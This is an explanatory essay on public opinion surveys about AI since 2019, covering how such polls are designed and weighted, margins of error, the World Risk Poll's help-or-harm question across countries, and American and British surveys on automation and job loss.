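# What the public fears and understands about AI: surveys since 2019

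## What surveys about AI ask, and how to read their numbers

Universities, governments and polling firms survey the public about artificial intelligence (AI) by asking a sample of people a fixed set of questions, to estimate what a whole population knows about the technology and expects from it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of 189 such surveys from 2014 to 2023, a period in which they became more common. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a typical result from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. In June 2026, 52% of US adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. To judge the 2026 figure, a reader has to know what kind of question Pew asked and how it used answers from only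 3,488 people to estimate the views of a whole country.

### Four kinds of question

Awareness means only having heard of AI. Pew measures it by asking, "How much have you heard or read about AI?" In December 2022, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 26% of US adults answered "a lot", 59% "a little" and 15% "nothing at all" (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*). Nearly everyone in some countries has since heard of AI, which makes the question less useful. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's Public Engagement Survey found that 97% of adults were at least aware of AI (DSIT, 2026).

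Self-rated knowledge is what respondents say they know. A UK government tracker offers four answers. *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a summary from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), reports that in 2023, 12% chose the highest, "I have heard of AI and could explain what it is in detail". Another 54% said they could explain it partially, 29% said they had heard of it but couldn't explain it, and 5% said they had never heard of it. The question measures confidence, since respondents who say they can explain AI may be wrong about it.

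To test knowledge, a survey needs questions with right and wrong answers. In its 2022 survey Pew asked, "When using email, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The right answer was sorting messages into spam. The wrong ones were marking an email as read, scheduling an email for later and ordering emails by date, and respondents could also choose "not sure". Of those surveyed, 51% answered correctly, while guessing among the four would have produced 25%. Pew's six questions of this type formed a recognition test, in which people had to pick out the products that use AI. Thirty percent of adults answered all six correctly. Kennedy and colleagues found that even among those who had heard "a lot" about AI, only 47% did.

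Attitude questions have no right answer. Examples are Pew's question about concern and excitement, and a question in the World Risk Poll, a worldwide survey, about whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. These measure different things, since a person can be worried about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm. Neither measures fear as an emotion. Questions about feelings are rare. Dreksler and colleagues found that they made up 4% of the questions in their database, while 88% dealt with beliefs and judgements. Headlines about how many people "fear" AI are therefore usually based on questions about something milder.

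Commentators often conflate knowledge and attitude because they assume that people worry about a technology when they know too little about it. Researchers call this view the deficit model, and testing it requires measuring knowledge and attitude separately.

### Who answers

The best surveys use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. To get one, Pew draws addresses at random from a US Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household and selects the adult with the next birthday. People who agree join a standing, invitation-only panel, and Pew draws the sample for each survey from its members.

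People drop out at each stage of a panel survey. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the rates for the June 2026 survey. Of the people Pew first approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited onto the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by June. Of the panel members sampled for the June survey, 86% completed it. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%, though a press release could correctly quote either 86% or 3%. DSIT, which has no standing panel, wrote to 83,694 random addresses and estimated that 21% of the adults living there responded, a rate that should be compared with Pew's 3% rather than its 86%.

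A low response rate biases a survey when the people who don't respond would have answered differently, for example if people who dislike technology tend to ignore invitations to web surveys. Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Pew matches its sample on age, sex, education, race, religion, party, past vote and, usefully for surveys about AI, how often people go online. It cannot match on traits for which it has no reliable population figures, probably including general suspicion of new technology.

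Most research on AI opinion uses weaker samples. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster picks a set of them who resemble the population. Among 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 18% had probability samples, 39% had online samples with some quota or adjustment, and 43% had online samples with neither. The database is mostly academic papers, so these shares may not hold for the large commercial polls.

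In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling, its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, acknowledged that opt-in panels may match probability samples on a simple question put to all adults. Their errors show up among young adults and in estimates of rare behaviour, partly because some panel members rush through for the money and tend to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Pew has a stake in defending its more expensive method, though Kennedy also said that some probability polls with poor weighting had been badly wrong about recent elections. The errors among young adults matter here because differences between age groups are among the most widely reported findings in surveys about AI.

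Pollsters can offer people with no opinion an answer such as "not sure", or record that answer only when somebody volunteers it. Pew did both in June 2026. When it asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, it offered "not sure", and 14% chose it. When it asked about concern and excitement, it didn't offer "not sure", and 1% gave no answer (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Part of that gap may reflect a real difference, since people know their own feelings better than they know the labour market of the 2040s. But some respondents without a view may well have chosen the middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which drew 37%.

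### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The margin of error measures how large that luck is likely to be. For a simple random sample of n people, in which a share P gives a certain answer, the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(P(1−P)/n)

The square root is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. The 1.96 comes from the bell curve. About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which is why pollsters speak of 95% confidence.

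For n = 1,000 and P = 0.5, P(1−P)/n is 0.25/1,000, or 0.00025. The square root of that is 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. If half of such a sample say they are worried, the true share could easily be anywhere between 47% and 53%. Pollsters usually quote the margin for P = 0.5 because it is largest there; for an answer that 10% of people give, it would be 1.9 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many respondents. The size of the country makes almost no difference, so a sample of 1,000 is about as precise for India as for Ireland.

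For Pew's 3,488 respondents the formula gives 1.7 points, but Pew states 1.8. The difference comes from weighting. Suppose that a group makes up 40% of the population but only 200 of 1,000 respondents. To correct this, the pollster counts each of the 200 twice and each of the other 800 as three-quarters of a person. This also doubles the effect of any chance differences between those 200 and the rest of their group. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, includes the standard measure of this loss of precision, the design effect. It equals the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the summed weights. In the example it is 1,000 × 1,250 / 1,000², or 1.25. Dividing 1,000 by 1.25 gives an effective sample of 800, which raises the margin from 3.1 to 3.5 points.

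Pew's margin of 1.8 points implies an effective sample of about 3,000. The gap between actual and effective sample size can be far greater. Pew's December 2022 survey had 11,004 respondents, which would give a margin of 0.9 points under the formula, but Pew stated a margin of 1.4. A simple random sample of about 4,900 people would have had the same margin.

The stated margin also applies only to a single percentage from the whole sample. Subgroups have wider margins, such as 4.3 points for the 930 adults under 30 in the 2022 survey. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that the margin is also wider for a change between two surveys. Concern about AI among Americans rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. If each year's figure has a margin of about 1.8 points, the margin for the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. Chance alone could therefore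 have produced that rise, though it could not plausibly have produced the 15-point rise since 2021.

The formula for the margin of error assumes random selection, so the calculation has no firm basis for opt-in panels. A pollster who reports a margin of error for an opt-in survey is assuming that matching and weighting have cancelled out the effects of self-selection.

In Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, 'Margin of Error' Gets New Scrutiny* (2020), Kennedy calls the margin of error a "fatally flawed metric" because it is the only measure of uncertainty that pollsters give and it covers only one source of error. It doesn't cover errors from nonresponse, question wording or misunderstanding, and a larger sample doesn't fix them. For example, one respondent may picture a humanoid robot and another a spam filter, but the pollster counts both answers as opinions about AI.

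### The position in 2019

Misunderstanding of AI was a particular problem in 2019. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few people had knowingly talked with an AI system beyond giving orders to a voice assistant. Most of the AI in daily use was built into other products, such as film recommendations, web search and automatic translation, but people tended to imagine something else. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2021) reviewed the surveys of the period. In the UK in 2018, a quarter of respondents mentioned robots when they described AI, and in an eight-country survey, 24% of the descriptions were futuristic, many of them drawn from science fiction. Companies, think tanks and governments had produced much of this research, and academics comparatively little.

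Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2019, was one of the first large academic surveys of American opinion about AI. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults from its online panel in June 2018, used matching to select 2,000 who resembled the population, and weighted the results. Zhang and Dafoe first tested what people took AI to be by giving some respondents a list of ten technologies and asking which used AI. Majorities picked social robots (64%), virtual assistants (63%) and driverless cars (56%). Only 36% picked Facebook's photo tagging and 28% picked recommendations on Netflix or Amazon, although both relied on AI. Some of these mistakes came from carelessness rather than ignorance, since only 68% of other respondents ticked industrial robots when given the same list and asked about "robotics".

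Before asking about support, Zhang and Dafoe gave respondents a short definition of AI and five examples of its use. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it, 28% did neither, and 10% did not know. Leaving out the last two groups would raise reported support to 65%.

Few respondents saw AI as an urgent danger. They rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years, well below cyber attacks and extreme weather. They were more pessimistic when Zhang and Dafoe described hypothetical machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. 34% expected the long-run effect on humanity to be bad, and 26% expected it to be good. The 34% includes the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction.

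## The World Risk Poll: one question put to 142 countries

Zhang and Dafoe surveyed only Americans, and in 2019 there was little or no data on what people in most developing countries thought about new technologies. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds safety work, tried to fill this gap with the World Risk Poll. For the first wave, the polling company Gallup interviewed people in 142 countries and territories, mostly about everyday dangers such as unsafe water and violent crime. It also asked whether AI would help or harm people in their country.

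### How Gallup found its respondents

All four waves of the World Risk Poll so far have been part of the Gallup World Poll, which Gallup has run since 2005 (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology*, 2026). In *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making*, Neudert, Knuutila and Howard (2020) reported that the first wave had 154,195 respondents, interviewed between 8 May 2019 and 17 January 2020. The country list in Lloyd's Register Foundation's methodology report (2019) shows a slightly later end date, with interviews in Jamaica continuing until 17 February 2020.

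Gallup phoned people in countries where at least 80% of the population had a telephone or where phone surveys were customary. Elsewhere it sent interviewers to homes in 100 to 125 small areas per country, picked at random. In each area the interviewer began at a fixed starting point, turned right and tried every third household. The interviewer listed everybody in the household aged 15 or over, and in most cases a computer then chose one of them at random. Most national samples had about 1,000 people, though Gallup interviewed 3,709 in China and 3,377 in India. It left out places that were dangerous or hard to reach. In China these were Xinjiang and Tibet, with about 5% of the population, and in Chad they were regions with about a quarter of the population.

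The World Risk Poll uses probability samples, but response rates varied widely. Gallup doesn't publish rates for single countries. The regional medians ranged from 6% in Northern America and 7% in Northern and Western Europe, where most interviews were by phone, to 80% in Central and Western Africa, where interviewers visited people in person. Comparing America with West Africa therefore means comparing the few Americans who agreed to be interviewed with something close to a cross-section of West Africans.

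The published margins of error are also too small for countries where Gallup interviewed people in person, because they allow for weighting but not for clustering. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten spread across the country. The design effect from clustering is 1 + (c − 1) × ρ, where c is the number of interviews per area and ρ measures how alike the answers within an area are. In the Foundation's example, c is 10 and ρ is 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of that, about 1.4. On those assumptions, the margin for China would be about 2.6 points instead of the stated 1.9.

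### The question and the 2019 answers

Interviewers asked about three technologies, with AI last. According to the questionnaire printed with the full report (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2019), they asked whether each one would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country" in the next 20 years, and added, "If you don't have an opinion about this, please just say so." They then read out genetically modified (GM) food, nuclear power for electricity, and "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", described as "often known as artificial intelligence".

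Interviewers could record "mostly help", "mostly harm" or "don't have opinion". They could record "neither" or "don't know" only if the respondent volunteered it. When respondents wanted to know what AI meant, interviewers only asked them to answer according to their own understanding. Clegg and Rzepa, of the Foundation and Gallup, say they tested the draft questionnaire in eight countries and nine languages. Even so, someone who had never heard of AI could base an answer only on a description of thinking robots. Many respondents must have been in that position, since only 54% of people in the countries surveyed in both 2019 and 2021 had used the internet in the month before the first interview.

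Worldwide, 41% said AI would mostly help, 30% said it would mostly harm, and 29% took neither side. Neudert and colleagues, who analysed the same data, put the share who said it would mostly help at 40%. Opinion on nuclear power was almost identical, with 40% expecting it to help and 29% expecting harm. People were much more hostile to GM food, which 21% expected to help and 48% to harm.

Views differed widely by region. Neudert and colleagues found the most pessimism in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 49% expected harm and 26% expected help. More people also expected harm than help in North America (47% to 41%) and Europe (43% to 38%). South Asians were evenly split. More people expected help than harm in Africa (41% to 31%) and especially in East Asia (59% to 11%). In China, only 9% expected AI to do mostly harm, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

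The Foundation found that trust in scientists predicted countries' answers better than wealth did. In countries where people trusted scientists less, more of them expected harm from AI. The share who said "mostly help" was nearly the same in high-income countries (44%) and low-income countries (45%).

Neudert and colleagues also compared occupations. Business executives and government officials were the most hopeful, with 47% expecting help and 36% harm. Professionals such as doctors and teachers came next, with 44% expecting help and 39% harm. Among construction and manufacturing workers, 35% expected help and 42% harm, and service workers such as maids and taxi drivers gave nearly the same answers. The long history of automation in those industries may explain this. Farm workers were the least worried, with 28% expecting harm, 38% expecting help and 17% saying they didn't know.

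I would not lean heavily on those occupational figures.

Farm workers and executives probably tend to live in different countries, so part of any gap between them reflects differences between countries. It is also odd that at least 36% expected harm in seven of the eight occupational groups, compared with 30% of people worldwide. Either people without jobs were much less pessimistic, or the occupational figures cover fewer countries.

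Older women were less likely than younger women to expect AI to help, but no more likely to expect harm. Among women aged 15 to 29, 42% expected help, compared with 28% of women aged 65 and over, while 31% of each group expected harm. The older women were more likely to have no opinion (41% against 27%).

### The 2021 repeat

Gallup asked about AI again in 2021, interviewing 125,911 people in 121 countries. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *A Digital World* (2022) reports that 39% of respondents expected AI to mostly help and 28% expected it to mostly harm. Another 22% had no opinion, 8% didn't know or refused to answer, and 2% said "neither". More men (42%) than women (35%) expected AI to mostly help.

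The large group without an opinion makes these results easy to misreport. *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, a news summary from Lloyd's Register Foundation, reported that "only 39%" of the world's population expected AI to mostly help. That sounds pessimistic, although optimists outnumbered pessimists by 11 points. The Foundation's infographic *Will AI help or harm us?* (2023) ranks countries by the ratio of optimists to pessimists and so ignores everyone else. On that measure, Iceland (48% help, 14% harm) is more optimistic than Germany (59% and 20%), even though a larger share of Germans expected AI to help.

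South Koreans were the most hopeful, with 70% expecting help and 15% harm, followed by Finns and Japanese. At the other end, 62% of Tanzanians and 57% of Kenyans and Ugandans expected harm. Americans were divided, with 32% expecting help and 34% harm.

People with internet access were more optimistic. Among them, 44% expected AI to help and 26% expected it to harm, compared with 28% and 32% of people without access. The difference remained among people with the same level of education, though it may have little to do with knowing more about AI. Internet use also varied by region, with 73% of people in Eastern Asia having been online in the past month, compared with 29% in Eastern Africa.

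Religion raises the same difficulty. Among people who said religion was important in their daily lives, 32% expected AI to help, compared with 48% of everyone else. Only 17% of Eastern Asians called religion important, so the comparison is partly between Eastern Asia and the rest of the world. But the gap also appeared within the United States, where 25% of religious people and 43% of others expected help. The Foundation took this as a sign of theological unease about AI, which is possible, but Gallup didn't ask people for their reasons.

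Gallup also asked whether people would feel safe in a driverless car. Worldwide, 27% said yes and 65% said no, and the share saying yes didn't exceed 45% in any country. Only 8% gave no answer, far fewer than for the general question about AI, perhaps because a car is easier to imagine. Of the ten countries most hopeful about AI in general, as measured by the lead for "mostly help", only Denmark and Sweden were also among the ten where people felt safest about driverless cars.

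The Foundation had expected discrimination to matter, because biased software can treat some groups unfairly. In 16 countries, people who had experienced discrimination over their race, nationality, skin colour or sex were at least 10 percentage points more likely than other people to expect harm from AI. In Norway, Denmark and Sweden, 21% to 26% of those who had experienced discrimination expected harm, compared with 11% to 15% of other people. These groups can be small, and if one included 150 people, a figure of 26% would have a margin of error of about 7 points even before allowing for weighting. With well over 100 countries compared, a few gaps of 10 points could arise by chance.

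### How much China counts

Among all respondents worldwide, 39% expected AI to help and 28% expected it to harm. People who had experienced discrimination were evenly split, with 35% expecting help and 35% harm. Among those who hadn't, the figures were 33% and 32%. Both groups were therefore less hopeful than respondents overall, even though the two groups supposedly make up the whole sample.

Gallup couldn't ask about discrimination in China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so the Foundation left all three out of the analysis, according to a footnote. Leaving out China affects the combined results by far the most, because the Foundation weights each country by its population aged 15 and over. Chinese respondents gave only 2.4% of the interviews in 2019, but China has roughly a fifth of the world's people in that age group.

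In 2021, 56% of Chinese respondents expected help and 13% expected harm. Taking China out of the world figures, with a weight of 0.2, gives:

help without China = (39 − 0.2 × 56) / 0.8 ≈ 35%

harm without China = (28 − 0.2 × 13) / 0.8 ≈ 32%

Without China, the lead for "mostly help" shrinks from 11 points to 3, close to what the Foundation found in its analysis of discrimination. In 2019, 59% of Chinese respondents expected AI to mostly help and 9% expected it to mostly harm. Excluding them changes that year's worldwide result from 41% help and 30% harm to about 37% and 35%. In both years, most of the worldwide lead for "mostly help" came from China.

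Weighting by population is still the right way to estimate what a randomly chosen adult thinks, but it is a poor guide to opinion in a typical country. It also makes the world figure depend heavily on the survey in China, where a 5-point error moves the world figure by one point. China's weight affects other topics too. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026), the global changes since 2023 in harm from water, food and violent crime are smaller when the analysis excludes China.

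### Did opinion change between 2019 and 2021?

The Foundation described the 2021 results as similar to those of 2019. Among countries in both waves, "mostly help" went from 40% to 39% and "mostly harm" from 30% to 28%. The description is fair for the world as a whole but not for several regions, as the table shows. The last column gives the share who expected harm among people who answered either "mostly help" or "mostly harm".

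| Region | 2019: help / harm / neither side | 2021: help / harm / neither side | Harm among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 41 / 30 / 29 | 39 / 28 / 32 | 42% → 42% |
| Eastern Asia | 59 / 11 / 30 | 57 / 13 / 30 | 16% → 19% |
| Southern Asia | 31 / 33 / 36 | 31 / 36 / 33 | 52% → 54% |
| Northern America | 41 / 47 / 12 | 33 / 34 / 33 | 53% → 51% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 / 49 / 25 | 30 / 34 / 36 | 65% → 53% |
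| Southern Europe | 37 / 51 / 12 | 44 / 35 / 21 | 58% → 44% |
| Eastern Africa | 45 / 30 / 25 | 22 / 51 / 27 | 40% → 70% |

In Northern America, the share taking neither side rose from 12% to 33%, while the share expecting harm fell from 47% to 34% and the share expecting help fell from 41% to 33%. Among people who chose a side, the share expecting harm went from 53% to 51%, a change that chance could easily produce with samples of about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Canadians. So the fall in the share expecting harm doesn't mean North Americans had become more hopeful.

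Even this change is easy to exaggerate. Interviewers in 2019 had a separate code for "don't have opinion", but Neudert and colleagues' table for that year has columns only for "neither" and "do not know". The "don't have opinion" answers must be somewhere in the table, probably under "neither", which ranges from 12% to 21% across the regions. North America's 0% for "do not know" therefore doesn't show that everyone there had an opinion, since its 12% for "neither" probably includes people who didn't. When the Foundation reported "neither" separately in 2021, it came to 2% worldwide.

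A change in the question probably explains much of the rise. The answer codes stayed the same, and "neither" still counted only if someone volunteered it. In 2019, interviewers invited people only once to say if they had no opinion, before reading out all three technologies. People then judged GM food and nuclear power before they reached AI. In 2021, AI had its own question. According to the questionnaire in *A Digital World*, interviewers first said that there were now "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own". They then asked about help and harm and, immediately before people answered, invited them to say if they had no opinion.

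The Foundation's documents are inconsistent on this point. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Questions* (2025), the 2021 invitation appears only in a note for interviewers on what to say if somebody asks for an explanation. If that were correct, fewer people would have heard the invitation in 2021 than in 2019, and no-opinion answers should have become rarer. They jumped in Northern America, which fits the questionnaire in *A Digital World* better.

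Covid-19 also changed how Gallup reached people. According to the 2021 methodology report from Lloyd's Register Foundation (2022), 119 countries took part in both waves, and in 36 of them, including China, Gallup replaced home visits with phone calls. Gallup had always phoned people in the United States and Canada, so the switch can't explain the change in results there. It may have affected the results in China, where the share of people expecting harm rose from 9% to 13%, and therefore the world figure.

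Among Latin Americans who chose a side, the share expecting harm fell from 65% in 2019 to 53% in 2021, so no-opinion answers alone can't explain the change in the region. Both surveys covered the same countries, except that Guatemala was missing in 2021. Gallup interviewed people in person in all of these countries in 2019, so a switch to phone interviews in some of them may have contributed to the fall.

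Eastern Africa moved much further in the opposite direction, with the share of people expecting harm rising from 30% to 51%. Between the waves, the number of countries surveyed there fell from eleven to seven, as Ethiopia, Rwanda, Malawi and Madagascar dropped out. Their absence can't explain the whole rise. The four have a little under half of the original group's population, so if opinion in the other seven hadn't changed, almost nobody in the missing four could have expected harm in 2019. The first chapter of *A Digital World* carries the heading "People in low-income regions most wary of potential harms", but in 2019 people in low-income countries had been as hopeful as those in rich ones.

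The other technologies on the 2019 list may have influenced the answers about AI. Southern Europeans mostly expected harm from both GM food and nuclear power, and people who have just given that answer twice may tend to repeat it. Eastern Africans were more positive about GM food than people in any other region. When Gallup asked about AI by itself, Southern Europeans became more hopeful and Eastern Africans less so, as this explanation predicts. But it doesn't fit Eastern Asians, who disliked GM food in 2019 and still welcomed AI. Only an experiment that varied the question order could settle this.

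The series thus has a break between 2019 and 2021, a change of wording or method that makes the later results not comparable with the earlier ones. The regional shifts may include real changes of opinion, but the two waves can't show how large those changes were.

Gallup last asked about AI in the World Risk Poll in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Foundation's lists for 2023 and 2025 contain no question about AI. The closest is an open question about the greatest risk to people's safety in daily life, for which "Internet/technology related risks" is one of the categories.

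## Pew's surveys on automation and jobs in the United States

The World Risk Poll asked whether AI would help or harm people, but not how. In the United States, Pew had been asking about one possible harm, the loss of work to machines, since at least 2015. In spring 2019 it published results from questions that mentioned robots, computers and automation, but not AI.

### What Americans expected in December 2018

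Pew surveyed 2,524 adults online from 11 to 23 December 2018, mostly about what the country would be like in 2050. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019) gives the wording of each question and a margin of error of 2.5 points.

Pew asked how likely it was that in 30 years "robots and computers will do much of the work currently done by humans". Thirty percent of adults said this would definitely happen, 52% said it probably would, and 18% thought it wouldn't. Pew offered no "not sure" answer, so some of the 52% may have been guessing.

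The 82% includes everyone who expected machines to take over much of the work, whether or not they were worried about it. Pew asked this group whether the change would be good or bad for the country, and 69% said bad. So about 57% of all adults expected the change and thought it would be bad, while about 25% expected it and thought it would be good.

Pew then asked all respondents to suppose that machines did most of today's jobs. If that happened, 76% thought inequality between rich and poor would increase, and 33% thought the economy would create many new, better-paying jobs. Pew didn't ask whether people would struggle to find work. The closest question, which didn't mention machines, was about the average worker's job security in 2050, which 49% expected to be lower and 14% expected to be higher.

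The 76% is weaker evidence about automation than it seems, because respondents were no more likely to expect inequality to grow when asked to suppose that machines did most jobs than when asked about inequality in general. Earlier in the same survey, Pew asked whether the gap between rich and poor would grow or shrink over the next 30 years, and 73% said it would grow. Excluding people who gave no answer, the shares are 79% for the general question and 77% for the one about machines. Some respondents may have had automation in mind both times.

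Americans were also negative about the automation that had already happened. In Pew Research Center's *The future of work in the automated workplace* (2019), 48% said "the automation of jobs through new technology" had mostly hurt American workers, 22% said it had mostly helped and 28% said neither. Adults aged 50 and over were more likely than younger adults to say it had hurt workers (55% against 43%). Respondents were more positive about technology in general. In the same survey, 87% said science and technology would have a positive impact in solving the country's biggest problems, a higher share than for schools, the military or any other institution on the list.

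### Similar questions in other countries

Pew had asked about automation in nine other countries between April and August 2018, interviewing 9,670 people by phone or in person. Wike and Stokes (2018), in *In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation*, reported that the share expecting machines to do much of today's work within 50 years ranged from 66% in Hungary to 91% in Greece. At least 74% in every country thought ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs if that happened. The share who thought it would lead to new, better-paying jobs was highest in Canada, at 47%.

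Wike and Stokes used a 2015 figure for the United States, when 65% of Americans expected machines to do much of the work within 50 years. That was the lowest share among the ten countries, but they warned that opinion might have shifted. In December 2018, when Pew asked about the next 30 years instead of 50, the American figure was 82%, the same as Argentina's. Wike and Stokes had no American figure for the question about finding work.

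Expectations about automation also varied with people's views of the economy. In Argentina, 42% of those who thought their economy was in good shape expected automation to bring better-paying jobs, compared with 26% of those who thought it was in bad shape. Wike and Stokes found a similar pattern in most of the countries surveyed.

Northeastern University and Gallup's *Facing the Future* (2019) asked specifically about AI, surveying more than 10,000 people online in the US, the UK and Canada between April and June 2019. Among Americans, 71% said AI would eliminate more jobs than it created and 16% said the opposite. The British (60% and 23%) and Canadians (61% and 24%) were somewhat less pessimistic.

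Yet most people in all three countries had a favourable view of AI overall. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern-Gallup poll* (2019) reports that 67% of Americans expected AI's effect on how people work and live over the next ten years to be very or mostly positive. Since 71% expected a net loss of jobs, at least 38% must have expected both that loss and a good result overall. Majorities in each country also saw outsourcing jobs abroad as a bigger threat than AI.

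Surveys conflict on whether Americans support a basic income as a response to automation. *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* (Geiger, 2019) reports that 60% of Americans in Pew's May 2017 survey favoured a guaranteed income to meet everyone's basic needs if automation became widespread. Two years after Pew's survey, Northeastern University found that 57% of Americans opposed a universal basic income for people who lost their jobs to automation, while about three-quarters of Canadians and Britons supported it. Americans may have changed their minds, but much of the difference probably comes from how the surveys described the policy.

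### From robots to AI

In August 2024, Pew Research Center asked Americans how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, and 64% said there would be fewer. When it repeated the question in June 2026, 71% said so. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%, and the share who thought AI wouldn't make much difference fell from 14% to 10%.

McClain and Park found that the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose most among those under 30, from 61% to 73%, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Among those aged 65 and over, it rose from 58% to 63%.

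The 71% and the 82% from December 2018 come from different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that Americans had become less pessimistic. The older question was about whether robots and computers would do much of today's work within 30 years, which could happen without reducing the number of jobs if people moved into new ones. The newer question is about AI's effect on the number of jobs over 20 years, and it includes "not sure" as an answer. The series on AI has only two points so far.

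Pew also surveyed 5,273 employed adults about their own prospects in October 2024, according to a local news report, *U.S. workers more worried than hopeful about AI’s future in the workplace* (2025). In Pew Research Center's *Workers’ views of AI use in the workplace*, 52% said they felt worried about how employers might use AI in future, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. These total 150%, so many must have chosen more than one feeling. 32% expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run, 6% expected more and 31% expected little difference. The rest were unsure or hadn't heard of AI at work.

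Workers who already used AI in their jobs were more likely than others to expect fewer job opportunities (42% versus 30%), but also more likely to expect additional ones (15% versus 5%). Using AI seems to make people more certain that it will affect them, though people whose jobs are most exposed to AI may simply be more likely to use it.

The link between workers' education and their expectations about automation has weakened since Pew asked about robots. In December 2018, 47% of workers with no more than a high school diploma expected machines to do their type of work within 30 years, compared with 27% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. In October 2024, workers whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree were about as likely to expect fewer job opportunities because of AI (35%) as those without a bachelor's degree (33%). Only workers with a postgraduate degree were clearly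 less likely to expect this (24%). The questions differ, but the change makes sense if people associate robots with factories and AI with offices.

### British workers, students and employers in 2026

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) presents the first results of a survey that King's plans to repeat. In April 2026 the polling firm Opinium questioned 2,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over, of whom 1,215 were working. It also surveyed 1,000 university students, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 and 506 senior business decision-makers. Opinium weighted the public and student samples, but King's doesn't describe any random selection, so small differences between the groups mean little.

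| Group | Worried about the economic impact of job losses from AI | AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | AI will create as many jobs as it eliminates, or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 69% | 57% | 17% |
| Workers | 69% | 54% | 21% |
| University students | 68% | 55% | 33% |
| Employers | 63% | 37% | 49% |

The last two columns come from a single question that offered two views: that AI would eliminate "far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", or that it would create at least as many as it eliminated. Anyone who expected a small net loss had to pick one of these or say "don't know", the answer 26% of the public gave. The 57% is therefore not comparable with the 60% of Britons who told Northeastern University and Gallup in 2019 that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

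Students were both more alarmed and more hopeful than the public. Among students, 34% thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public, and 56% were excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 28%. Both figures were higher partly because fewer students answered "don't know".

Employers worried about the economy almost as much as their workers did, but expected less disruption in their own businesses. Fifty-nine percent of employers thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a prediction that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made in 2025. Only 26% expected AI to replace more than a quarter of the entry-level roles in their own organisation within three years. The shorter period explains some of that difference, but 44% of the public expected AI to replace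 that share of entry-level roles in general over the same three years.

King's also compared the UK with the United States, using a January 2026 survey of Americans by the polling firm Ipsos. More Americans (35%) than Britons (28%) agreed that AI would create enough new jobs to make up for those lost. But more Americans also disagreed (53% against 48%), because only half as many Americans as Britons said they didn't know.

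### Other people's jobs and one's own

People have consistently been calmer about their own jobs than about other people's. In Pew's 2015 survey, 65% of Americans expected machines to do much of today's work, but 80% didn't expect to lose their own jobs to automation and only 11% were concerned about their livelihood, according to Time's *Most People Think Robots Are Coming for Our Jobs*. When Pew asked about particular occupations in 2017, Geiger reports, 77% thought machines were likely to replace fast-food workers in their lifetimes, but only 30% thought this of their own jobs.

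Gallup found the same pattern among working Americans in 2017, when 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created and 23% worried about losing their own. By 2019 the share worried about their own jobs had fallen to 17%, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but expectations about jobs nationwide had hardly changed.

| Survey | About jobs in general | About one's own job |
|---|---|---|
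| Pew Research Center, US, December 2018 | 82% expected machines to do much of today's work | 36% of workers expected machines to do their type of work |
| Northeastern University and Gallup, US, 2019 | 71% expected a net loss of jobs | 17% of workers were worried |
| Northeastern University and Gallup, UK, 2019 | 60% expected a net loss of jobs | 34% of workers were worried |
| Northeastern University and Gallup, Canada, 2019 | 61% expected a net loss of jobs | 37% of workers were worried |
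| Pew Research Center, US, August and October 2024 | 64% expected fewer jobs in the country | 32% of workers expected fewer opportunities for themselves |
| King's College London, UK, April 2026 | 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses | 38% of workers were worried about their own job |

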